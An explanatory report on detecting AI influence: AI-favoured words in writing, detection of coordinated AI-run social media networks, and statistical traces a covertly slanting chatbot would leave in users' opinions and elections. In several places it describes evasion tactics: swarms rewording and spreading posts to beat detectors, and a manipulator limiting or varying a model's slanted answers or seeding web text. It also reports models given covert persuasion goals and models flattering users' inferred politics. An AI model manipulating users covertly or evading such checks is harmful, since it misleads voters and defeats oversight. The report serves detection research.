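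In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above its baseline 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (uncertainty range 22% to 63%). Its use rose only 9% in a sample covering all topics and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier, false release dates.

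Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a moderate overall rise in the use of 20 AI-associated words across 22.1 million words of podcasts, and no significant change in a group of their synonyms. They are less certain of the cause, because many of the 20 words were already becoming more common before 2022. Only five of the 20 rose significantly on their own, and one of those was "align", which people may be using more because they talk about aligning AI with human values.

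An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that a chatbot can have this effect. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people played with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The experiment can't show how long the habit lasts, but together with the timing of the change in podcasts, it makes some AI influence on speech likely.

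### A baseline that gets worse with age

If people pick up AI words, the old baseline becomes too low, and the method will count some authors who write without AI as AI users. If people avoid the words because they sound like AI, the baseline becomes too high and the method misses real use. People seem to have done both with "delve". By the end of the podcast data, its use was 15% below its baseline in science and technology and 35% below in the sample covering all topics.

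Small changes of this kind can greatly alter estimates of AI use. In one analysis, Holzwarth and colleagues found that 95% of full papers from 2025 contained at least one word from a fixed set of 251. Their estimate of 68% AI use implies that about 84% of papers written without AI would also contain one. If that share had risen to 90%, the true figure for AI use would be (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 50%. If it had fallen to 80%, the true figure would be 75%.

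Holzwarth and colleagues believe that changes in human vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing. That is plausible for 2025, only three years after ChatGPT appeared, but will become harder to defend. Researchers can't simply draw a new baseline from recent human writing because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, they often can no longer establish that a person wrote a text unaided.

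The mix of authors and subjects also changes, so *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* compares papers by the same authors over time and looks at function words, which depend less on the subject. Such comparisons help separate a change in writing from a change in who is writing, but they don't show whether an author has started using AI or only started to sound like it.

### Style and content

The wording of papers can change with or without a change in what they claim. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of change in 2.5 million papers from five disciplines. Of 14,484 common word stems, 796 became more frequent after 2022, 71 rose and then fell, and 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". The remaining 93% showed none of these patterns. The variety of words within papers followed its earlier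 trend, and the variety of topics mostly did too.

Health and life sciences seemed at first to be an exception. Their papers became noticeably more alike after 2022, and anyone looking only at the dates could easily have blamed AI. But much of the similarity came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, most of the increase in similarity disappeared.

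These results are good evidence against a sudden, general change in what scientists study, but much weaker evidence against small changes in what they conclude. Papers' conclusions can become more favourable to a drug or policy while their topics and technical terms stay the same. The study also has only three years of data after 2022, which makes gradual changes hard to detect.

Deciding which words are stylistic can be difficult. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that 13% of 71,993 words had changed significantly in frequency. It compared older texts with AI paraphrases, which keep the same subject, and attributed part of the change to AI and part to new topics. In Lee's Korean study, three language models independently sorted the marker words. Counting only the words that all three classified as purely stylistic reduced the gap from 33.0 points to 14.7.

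Some changes in style affect content. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, estimated that AI had influenced 26.9% of civil-engineering abstracts in 2025. The abstracts they classified as likely AI-influenced used fewer cautious words such as "may", "could" and "suggest". An engineer might act on the claim "this coating reduces corrosion" but not on "this coating may reduce corrosion". Still, authors who use AI may have been more confident to begin with, and the classification relied on marker words in single abstracts, so it surely includes some mistakes.

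A better test would ask a model to revise cautious abstracts from before 2022 and count how many uses of "may" remain. Even that would measure only how the model changes a text, not whether the changes affect what readers believe. AI wording shows that a model probably had the opportunity to influence the content, but not that it did. An author can also remove this evidence by replacing every "delve" with "explore", without removing any slant the model introduced.

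## Can networks of AI-run accounts be told from independent people?

Investigators can often tell a careless network of AI-run accounts from independent people, but tests published in 2026 suggest that a quiet network would mostly escape detection. Word counts don't help much, because posts are short and many honest people write with AI. Most methods measure how similar accounts are to one another. For example, if fifty accounts share the same ten obscure links within minutes of one another, somebody is probably coordinating them.

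### Looking for accounts that behave alike

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method, roughly as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour that independent people would rarely share, such as posting the same images, using the same hashtags in the same order, or posting at the same times. Leave out accounts with too few posts to judge.
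2. Record which accounts did what. Give popular items less weight, since thousands of strangers may share a celebrity's post.
3. Score each pair of accounts by how much their records overlap, and keep only the pairs that are more alike than independent users would be.
4. Extract the clusters of accounts that are still connected, and inspect them by hand.

The third step needs a baseline, which can easily be wrong. Suppose 10,000 people each share 10 links, picked independently from 1,000 equally popular ones. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of people, about 50 will have four or more links in common by chance, and probably none will have five. Five shared links would look like good evidence of coordination. But if a big news story leads everyone to choose from the same 100 links, about 34,000 pairs will share five or more without any coordination.

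Pacheco and colleagues left a formal test against chance to later work. In several case studies, they kept only the most similar 0.5% or 1% of pairs of accounts. Such a cut-off always flags some accounts, even if all of them are independent, which is one reason to inspect the clusters by hand.

Coordination can also be open. On one day before the 2018 US midterms, the largest cluster detected was 404 accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags. The accounts were using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. Many may well have belonged to real people who supported gun control.

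### One study's error rates

Twitter (now X) used to publish the records of accounts it had suspended for taking part in state-backed campaigns. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Luceri, Pantè and colleagues used 49 million tweets from 9,663 of these accounts. For comparison, they collected tweets from about 159,000 ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags at the same time. They built a network for each of five behaviours, merged them, and trained a classifier on the result.

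With the campaigns from all countries pooled, the classifier found 70% of the campaign accounts, and 95% of the accounts it flagged belonged to a campaign. If those rates apply to the whole dataset, it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of ordinary accounts.

The dataset probably makes the classifier look better than it is. It has about 5,100 tweets per campaign account and only about 80 per ordinary account, so the campaign accounts had many more chances to overlap with other accounts. Twitter had also already caught the campaign accounts, by methods it never fully explained.

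No single behaviour worked everywhere. This table gives the share of campaign accounts that appeared in the network for each behaviour:

| Campaigns from | Same retweets | Same links | Same hashtag sequences | Similar text | Any of the five behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58% | 77% | 17% | 32% | 84% |
| Cuba | 94% | 44% | 82% | 73% | 97% |
| Russia | 59% | 94% | 60% | 90% | 97% |

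Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?* (2020), after 463 experiments on Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns. They could consistently distinguish a campaign's posts from ordinary posts after training on earlier examples, but they found no stable set of features that would detect every campaign. For example, Russian accounts mentioned national politicians next to links to local news, while Venezuelan accounts retweeted only certain people and topics. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) also reports that classification got worse with unfamiliar campaigns and with legitimate community activity.

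Alizadeh and colleagues plausibly suggest that the campaigns were recognisable because they relied on relatively low-skilled workers, often foreigners who had to learn what a normal post looks like, and because managers probably judged all the workers by the same targets. A language model has already been trained on millions of normal posts, so it may not share the workers' difficulty in imitating them.

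### How a swarm could avoid looking alike

Schroeder and colleagues describe a new threat they call a malicious AI swarm, a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in varied words, adapt to people's responses and need little supervision. The usual tests look for accounts too similar to be independent, but a swarm could give every account its own face, slang and posting rhythm. It could also try many small variations of a message and spread whichever worked best. If the agents synchronised with a central program only occasionally, investigators would have few commands to trace.

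Coordinated accounts have already adjusted their posting intervals and imitated the language of genuine communities, according to studies cited in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026). Complete AI swarms are still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends measuring the degree to which a campaign resembles a swarm, and lists the effects of swarms as a subject for future research.

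AI personas might also be detectable because they are too consistent. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave four small language models eight political personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right one, and had them reply to 180 discussions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The replies were very consistent with each persona's tone and ideology, and became more ideological when the models had to answer a counter-argument. People vary in tone and sometimes concede a point, so an account that never does either might be suspicious.

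The evidence for this signature is thin, however. One of the four models scored all the replies, including its own, and it judged how well each reply fitted its persona rather than how it differed from what a person would write. Olejnik also cites work by Kovač and colleagues, who found that most models express values less stably than people do. An operator worried about excessive consistency can also instruct the model to vary its mood.

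Tests for coordination must also allow for genuine bursts of activity. On June 13, 2025, the first day of a war between Iran and Israel, 195 public Telegram channels posted 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, about ten times as many as on a typical day that summer. A tenth of the messages these channels forwarded that summer went out within about two minutes of the original post. A test that treats speed and sudden volume as suspicious would raise false alarms when a war breaks out.

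Even real coordination among AI accounts may have no organiser. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

### Tests on AI-run accounts

The Telegram figures come from *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026). To test detectors on campaigns whose members were known for certain, the researchers used AI to write fictional campaigns and added them to the records of the real channels. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels, and each channel posted ten ordinary messages a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed the campaign's claim.

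Each score below is the chance that a test ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Test | Easy campaign | Score | Harder campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy one post | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
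| Similar meaning | Four posts a day | 1.00 | One post a day with a vague claim | 0.87–0.94 |

A test for shared links worked perfectly, but only if the campaign posted a link. So an operator with a language model can evade three of the tests with almost no effort. The test for similar meaning is much harder to evade by rewording, and it easily matched Russian posts with English ones.

The test isn't much use in practice against the quietest campaign, despite its respectable score of 0.87. On average, fewer than one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to that campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it had to wrongly flag 16.6% of the real ones. With ten campaign channels among 195 real ones, that means eight correct flags and about 32 false ones.

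The false alarms were also unevenly distributed, affecting about 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels. These rates are rough because some of the groups were small. Channels that relay the same news agencies or the same government line are coordinated in a sense, so they can trigger false alarms.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then repeated the experiment on a simulated Telegram where AI also wrote the ordinary channels. Those channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones on the measure of similar meaning, and that test's score fell to about 0.6. The campaign channels also posted more cover messages in the simulation, which explains part of the fall. Still, if people increasingly write with the same few models, real platforms may become more like the simulation.

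In the simulation, some ordinary channels repeated the campaign's claims after seeing them, and the test wrongly flagged a number of these channels as members of the campaign. On a real platform, the test could mistake people a campaign has persuaded for accounts it runs.

Checking individual posts for AI text doesn't solve the problem. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors on single posts from a dataset built around fox8, a real network of AI-run accounts. They scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on the same scale. New detectors trained on AI imitations of real Reddit and Telegram users scored up to 0.97 on similar imitations but only about 0.72 on the fox8 dataset.

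People may notice things that software misses. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a test platform with 80 bots that had learned to avoid a detector. Combining participants' reports with software predictions worked better than using either alone. But only 86 people took an active part, and native English speakers scored 0.52 on a measure that combines precision with the share of bots found, while the others scored 0.15.

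### How real operations came to light

Influence networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, according to Hanhijärvi's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026). Statistics played at most a supporting part in discovering the best-documented cases of AI-run influence.

**Operator error** exposed the fox8 network on Twitter. The bots tweeted the standard refusals that ChatGPT gave to some of the operator's requests. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts. Most of a sample of 100 were probably people quoting ChatGPT, but some of the rest kept linking to the same three dubious websites. Those links led to 1,140 accounts, which mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

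The coordination was clear once Yang and Menczer had identified the fox8 bots. Any two of the bots were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group. But Botometer, a widely used tool that scores accounts one at a time, rated nearly all of the bots as human. When Yang and Menczer tried a method based on OpenAI's text detector on 1,986 random accounts, it classified 815 of them as bots, but a manual check of the 250 highest scorers found only a few that looked suspicious.

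Mistakes also helped investigators identify a network of more than 500 pro-Russian Telegram accounts, which Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes. Some profiles accidentally included the prompt for generating replies. Shared profile pictures and similar phrases helped too, as signs of coordination. The accounts also posted about politics when it was irrelevant. When a channel posted a video of a Peruvian police officer in a Grinch costume raiding a drug den, they responded within minutes with 28 indignant messages about world politics, some mentioning Ukraine. Other users of the targeted channels complained about bots.

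**Provider records** exposed the Russian campaign for the International Burke Institute. OpenAI first investigated AI-generated social media posts, then saw what else the same ChatGPT users were doing. One had made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about five countries and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. To an outsider, those channels might have looked unrelated. Olejnik had argued a year earlier that covert operators couldn't safely rely on a provider's model because the provider can see how they use it. The provider has no such records when operators run a small model on their own computer.

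Investigators already familiar with the suspected group seem to have exposed a fake video shortly before the November 2026 US midterms. On October 20 a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The group had spread a similar false accusation against Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota during the previous election.

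The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim about Talarico when NewsGuard asked them about it. Reliable sources had published little about the accusation by then, so the chatbots had hardly any information to contradict it. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was trying to reach chatbots, but a voter who got the claim from one had no easy way to see that it came from a fake video.

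For several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments under invented identities on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Olejnik also used. They did not tell the forum's members, who learned of the experiment only in April 2025, after the researchers had disclosed it to the moderators. Reddit later said that it had detected many of the accounts. People go to ChangeMyView to challenge arguments, so it should have been one of the harder places for AI accounts to pass as human. Olejnik cites an unattributed report which found that AI comments in the forum could be more persuasive than human ones, especially if they were personalised.

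### The campaigns nobody caught

Alizadeh and colleagues counted 96 online political influence campaigns against 30 countries between 2013 and 2019. We cannot tell from this count how many campaigns went undetected. The true number was not much higher than 96 if investigators caught nearly all campaigns, but about 960 if they caught one in ten.

Detectors' error rates don't fill this gap. Luceri and colleagues' classifier missed 30% of the accounts that Twitter had caught, and nobody knows what share it would miss of the accounts that Twitter never noticed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that labels based on takedowns are biased toward what platforms can already detect.

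Comparing two lists of discovered campaigns can help a little in estimating how many exist. Suppose academics and an AI company each find 20 campaigns, and 10 are on both lists. The company found half of the academics' campaigns, so if the two searches are independent, it probably found about half of all campaigns, which makes about 40 in total. But careless campaigns are easier for both to find. If another 60 campaigns were careful enough to escape both searches, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 40 when the true total was 100.

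The known AI campaigns are probably more careless than the rest, since investigators found several of them through their carelessness. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" for this reason, and note that a basic keyword filter would have kept the refusals off Twitter. The known campaigns are therefore weak evidence that AI campaigns in general are careless. Researchers can measure the miss rate by planting test campaigns, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, but only for tactics they thought of.

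## What traces would influence spread across millions of AI conversations leave?

A chatbot that slants its own answers needs no fake accounts, so investigators would have no network of them to look for. They would have to find evidence in what its users believe, write, buy or vote for. Six patterns in such data could suggest that a model is influencing people. Most can also arise when nobody has a hidden aim, and several already have arisen that way.

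### The same shift among one model's users

If a model has a slant, its users' views should drift in the same direction. Researchers could measure this by asking the same people the same questions every few months and recording which chatbot each person uses.

Experiments with writing assistants show that such a drift is possible. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes the social media experiment mentioned at the start. After writing with an assistant that praised social media, 45% of people called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Only 10% of people who already agreed with their assistant noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, while 30% of those who disagreed noticed.

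*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants moved almost half a point toward the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even if they had accepted none of its suggestions. Warning them about the bias didn't prevent the shift. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that slanted summaries above search results also moved opinions in an experiment with 2,004 people.

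In all these experiments the researchers chose the slant. An ordinary chatbot's slant is probably weaker, and it may not push everyone the same way. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that six models adjusted their answers to conservative users enough to put all six closer to Republicans than to Democrats on most highly partisan questions. If models do this in ordinary use, they could push conservatives to the right and progressives to the left without moving the average. There is some evidence against this, though. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which Trump supporters leaned more toward Biden after debating with a model.

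Even a single deliberate aim can have different effects in different countries. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro covert goals in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. The results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Shared errors would be better evidence of AI influence than shared opinions. Thousands of people can come to support a tax cut for different reasons, but if they all give the same wrong figure for its cost, they probably got it from the same source. People do pick up errors from AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 33%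 of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

A shared opinion may come from the news, and a shared error may come from a popular article or an ordinary mistake by the model. A manipulator could avoid shared errors by choosing which true facts to present. Slanting only some conversations would also make the influence harder to detect. Srivastav and colleagues note that a hidden intention may appear only with certain phrasings or kinds of user, which would dilute any shift in the average.

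### Shifts that follow a release, a ban or an outage

If a model causes a drift, the drift should begin when people gain access to the model. The clearest example so far comes from the petition website Change.org, which fully launched an AI writing tool in the US, Britain and Canada in October 2023, eleven weeks before Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared the change in petitions from those three countries with the change in Australian ones. The tool made the typical petition 49% longer and made petitions 23% more similar to one another.

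This is strong evidence, because Australian petitions had followed the same trends as the others before the tool arrived, and people who wrote petitions both with and without access to it showed the same change. Even so, petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a single comment, which shows that a model can transform what people write without visibly affecting what happens next.

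Withdrawing a model gives a similar test, but Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in April 2023 shows how fragile the results can be. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers in Italy with others in Austria and France, and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the suspension. That figure refers to software releases, which a developer made on only about 2.4% of days. It was also the only statistically significant result among the paper's eight estimates for those two days, which covered four measures of activity for two groups of developers.

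A year later, the same researchers published *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a new version with more than 36,000 developers, an extra comparison country and different measures of output. They had previously found that the ban halved output. Now they found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, and less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Their task was easier than looking for a covert slant, because they knew the exact date of the ban and had detailed records. Some Italians probably got round the ban with private networks, and rival chatbots were still available.

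Outages are shorter but more frequent. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) compared 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages. The strongest common movement in share prices explained 11.4% of their variation during outages and 17.0% otherwise. This is what one would expect if ChatGPT normally gives many investors similar advice. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also found less trading during outages.

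Cheng and colleagues found that the AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run, while Xiaoxue He considers it a shared overreaction. Neither interpretation involves a hidden aim. Xiaoxue He had no record of which investors used ChatGPT or what they asked it.

Outages are much less useful for studying beliefs. An investor who can't reach ChatGPT may put off a trade for an hour, but a voter it has persuaded over six months won't change back in that time.

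Another event may happen on the same date as a model release. The Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump on November 6. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans' political messages to chatbots then became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while messages from other countries did not. If a company had released a new model that day, researchers could easily have attributed the change to the model.

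A manipulator could use such a coincidence as cover, or increase the slant so gradually that there is no date to test.

### Larger shifts where use is heavier

Influence should usually grow with exposure, so people who use a model every day should shift more than people who use it once a month. Studies of the Italian ban show this pattern. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that the ban hurt financial analysts more if their earlier reports looked AI-assisted.

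Changes in opinion are hard to attribute to AI because heavy users may differ from light users to begin with. Zu analysed 4.30 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025, of which 3.9% touched on politics. In the largest of the three datasets, the share was 2.6% for conversations with a single user message and 12.4% for those with eleven or more. This is partly because a long conversation has more chances to touch on politics. But people who discuss politics with a chatbot at length probably also follow the news more closely, and their opinions might move more even without AI. People who come to agree with a chatbot for other reasons might also use it more because they then enjoy it more.

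The share of conversations about politics also varies by source. It was 18.7% among conversations that people had chosen to share publicly, but less than 4% in the other two datasets. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that such records are more realistic than laboratory experiments but are not designed to show cause and effect.

One partial solution is to measure people's exposure by something they didn't choose in response to AI. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where AI could easily do the students' work with courses where it couldn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. A course's use of essays or supervised exams in 2021 had nothing to do with ChatGPT, but teachers have since changed their rules and grading, which also affects the comparison. It is harder to think of an equivalent for political opinions.

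A manipulator could hide this pattern by limiting how many slanted answers each person gets. If a model slanted only one answer per person per month, daily users would get no more slanted answers than people who open the app twice a month.

### Differences between users of different models

A slant in one model should set its users apart from everyone else. Suppose support for a measure rises from 51% to 54% among users of model A, and from 50% to 51% among other people. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the effect of model A is

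(54 − 51) − (51 − 50) = 2 percentage points.

Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences, and the studies of Change.org and the Italian ban relied on it. It accounts for A's users being more favourable to begin with, but not for people choosing their own model, which could produce the same 2 points in at least two ways even if A has no influence.

The first is that A's users may not be the same people in both surveys. Suppose a popular speech raises support by one point everywhere, which takes A's original users from 51% to 52%. By the second survey, a fifth of A's users are new, and 62% of these new users support the measure. Support among A's users is then 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 62 = 54%. If the other group is much larger, losing these people hardly changes its 51%.

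Surveying the same people twice would solve that problem, but not the second one, which is that people react differently to the same news. Suppose the speech raises support by four points among people under 40 and has no effect on anyone older. If three-quarters of A's users and a quarter of the others are under 40, support rises by three points among A's users and by one point among the others, so the difference is again two points.

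Researchers could compare people of the same age, but they can adjust only for traits they have measured. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, warns that even developers in similar countries may differ in ways that bias the estimate. Assigning people to models at random would remove the problem.

Comparing models also hides any slant they share, such as the left lean that *PoliticsBench* (2026) found in seven of eight models and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found in larger models. If two models each move their users two points to the left, the difference between their users is zero. To find a shared lean, researchers would need to compare users with people who don't use chatbots, and those two groups probably differ in age and interests even more than users of different models do.

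A manipulator could exploit this by getting the same slant into several models, for example by planting text on the web that all of them would learn from. The difference would also shrink if A's users repeated its arguments to friends in the comparison group, because that group's views would then shift too.

### Loss of variety

People who get their ideas from the same model may become more alike. Researchers can measure this in written work by how similar texts are on average, as Corpus and colleagues did with petitions, and in choices by how often two people pick the same thing.

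Looking for a loss of variety is a poor way to find a small shift on a yes-or-no question. When support among A's users is 51%, the chance that two randomly chosen users disagree is 2 × 0.51 × 0.49, or 49.98%. When support reaches 54%, the chance is still 49.68%. Loss of variety is easier to see where people have many options, such as which shares to buy or which argument to make.

Open AI use also very often reduces variety. Change.org openly offered its tool to help people write petitions, and nobody seems to have intended to make the petitions more alike. People may also converge because a chatbot has corrected a misconception, in which case the loss of variety is an improvement.

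A manipulator could have the model give each user a different argument for the same conclusion, in different words. A test for similar wording would miss this, so detecting the influence would require comparing the conclusions.

### Too many narrow wins

Someone who wants to control a parliament gains nothing from extra votes in a safe seat. If they could steer the close races precisely, their side would win too many of them by a hair. The usual check for this is a density test:

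1. Choose the side that might be benefiting, and work out its margin of victory or defeat in every race.
2. Count the races it narrowly won and the races it narrowly lost.
3. Compare the two counts. If nobody can control results that precisely, small accidents such as rain or a late bus decide the closest races, and the counts should be about equal.

With 200 races decided by less than half a percentage point, each side should win about 100, give or take 7. The chosen side would win 120 or more by chance about 0.3% of the time.

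A real imbalance of this kind, in elections to the US House of Representatives, started a long dispute. In *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, Caughey and Sekhon (2011) examined House races from 1942 to 2008 and found that the winners of very close races had usually started with more money and experience, and more often belonged to the party that already held the seat. These advantages were even clearer in the closest of these races. They thought the main cause was what campaigns did on or before election day, rather than recounts or fraud afterwards.

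Eggers, Fowler and colleagues (2015), in *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects*, looked for the same imbalance in more than 40,000 close races, including House races from other periods, American state and city elections, and elections in nine other countries. They found it nowhere else, and they doubted the explanations others had proposed for the House imbalance. Chance is a plausible alternative. If someone examines 20 kinds of honest election, the probability that at least one will look unusual at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. It is also hard to see how a campaign could know it was about to lose by 0.2 points and do just enough to win.

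The choice of side in the first step can hide an effect. If sitting members of both parties win too many close races, a count of narrow Democratic wins and losses may look normal because the two excesses cancel out. An investigator looking for AI influence would have to guess whom it benefits before choosing a side.

The density test would also miss a general slant. If a chatbot adds one point to a party's margin everywhere, some narrow defeats become narrow wins, but slightly larger defeats become narrow defeats and replace them. The party wins more seats, yet its narrow wins and narrow defeats remain about equally common. An excess appears only if someone can target a specific result. Russian officials could hit whole-number percentages because they wrote down the results themselves. Someone influencing voters through a chatbot would have to rely on polls, which are often wrong by several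 points, so they would be wise to aim for a comfortable win. The test is therefore better suited to detecting altered counts than persuaded voters.

### A hidden aim or an unintended lean?

Even if researchers dealt with all these problems and established that model A moved its users by 2 points, they still wouldn't know whether anyone had intended it. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* cites work by Ceron and colleagues, who found that most of the political training text they classified leaned left. A model that picked up a lean from such text could move users in one direction and make their views more alike, with the effect starting at the model's release and growing with use. Researchers couldn't use any of those patterns to tell an inherited lean from an aim someone had planted.

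Comparing models can work better if the shift is narrow. A lean learned from millions of documents should affect many related questions, and probably other models too. Suppose model A's users become more favourable to one company's merger but not to mergers in general, while users of models with a similar political lean don't change. An ordinary lean would not explain this well. A manipulator could disguise the aim by having the model favour mergers generally, but would then be shifting opinion on many questions that don't help the company.

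A stronger slant where the outcome is in doubt would also help distinguish deliberate influence from an unintended lean. A larger total shift in opinion in closely fought districts wouldn't be enough, because people there may talk to chatbots about politics more. But an unintended lean would be an unlikely explanation if each conversation also had a larger effect there, or if the model's answers to the same question were more slanted there. Researchers would need to link conversations to places and to later opinions, which outsiders can rarely do.

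Reading the conversations for manipulative language might not show whether an AI was covertly influencing people. When Akbulut and colleagues told a model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only its covert goal. The two sets of instructions were about equally effective at changing opinions on policy.

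If xAI's account of why Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views is right, even a very specific pattern can have an innocent origin. A narrow shift that benefits someone is a good reason to inspect a model's instructions and training records, but those are still needed as evidence of intent.

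## How large must an effect be before it can be seen?

A shift of half a percentage point can decide an election, but election results alone will almost never reveal it. Ordinary causes make votes vary too much, and they tend to move votes in the same direction everywhere at once. Randomized experiments have detected effects below half a point, but only with millions of participants.

### How many contests it takes

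Suppose a forecaster predicts a party's share of the vote in many local contests, and suspects that hidden influence adds *d* points to it in all of them. Without influence, the predictions are right on average, but each one typically misses by *s* = 3 points in one direction or the other. (Formally, *s* is the standard deviation of the misses.) If the misses are independent of one another, the number of contests needed follows in four steps:

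1. The average miss over *n* contests typically differs from zero by *s*/√*n*, just by chance.
2. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the forecaster raises the alarm when the average miss in the party's favour exceeds 1.645 × *s*/√*n*.
3. For 80% power, the true shift must be larger than this threshold by another 0.842 × *s*/√*n*.
4. The smallest shift that the test reliably detects is therefore *d* = 2.49 × *s*/√*n*, which means that *n* = 6.2 × (*s*/*d*)².

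For a shift of half a point, *s*/*d* is 6, and the forecaster needs about 223 contests. That seems feasible, since Britain elects 650 members of parliament at once. The number grows quickly as the shift gets smaller, and detecting a shift of a tenth of a point would take more than 5,500 contests.

### When the contests move together

Forecasts for different contests in the same election usually miss in the same direction, because a scandal or a polling error affects every contest. Suppose the 3-point miss has a part that all contests share, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a local part with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The squares of these standard deviations add up to about 9, the square of 3. The shared part contributes a quarter of that, so the misses in any two contests have a correlation of 0.25.

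Averaging over more contests shrinks the local part but leaves the shared part untouched. The standard deviation of the average miss is

√(2.25 + 6.75/*n*),

which never falls below 1.5 points. No number of contests in one election can therefore reliably reveal a shift smaller than 2.49 × 1.5, or about 3.7 points.

A forecaster who overlooks the correlation will also raise many false alarms. With 223 contests and the threshold from step 2, the false-positive rate is about 41% instead of 5%. Raising the threshold enough to bring the rate back to 5% reduces the chance of detecting a half-point shift from 80% to about 9%.

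More elections would help, because each has its own common shock. But even with unlimited contests in each election, detecting a constant half-point shift would take 56 elections, or more than a century at one every two years.

### Comparing exposed with unexposed places

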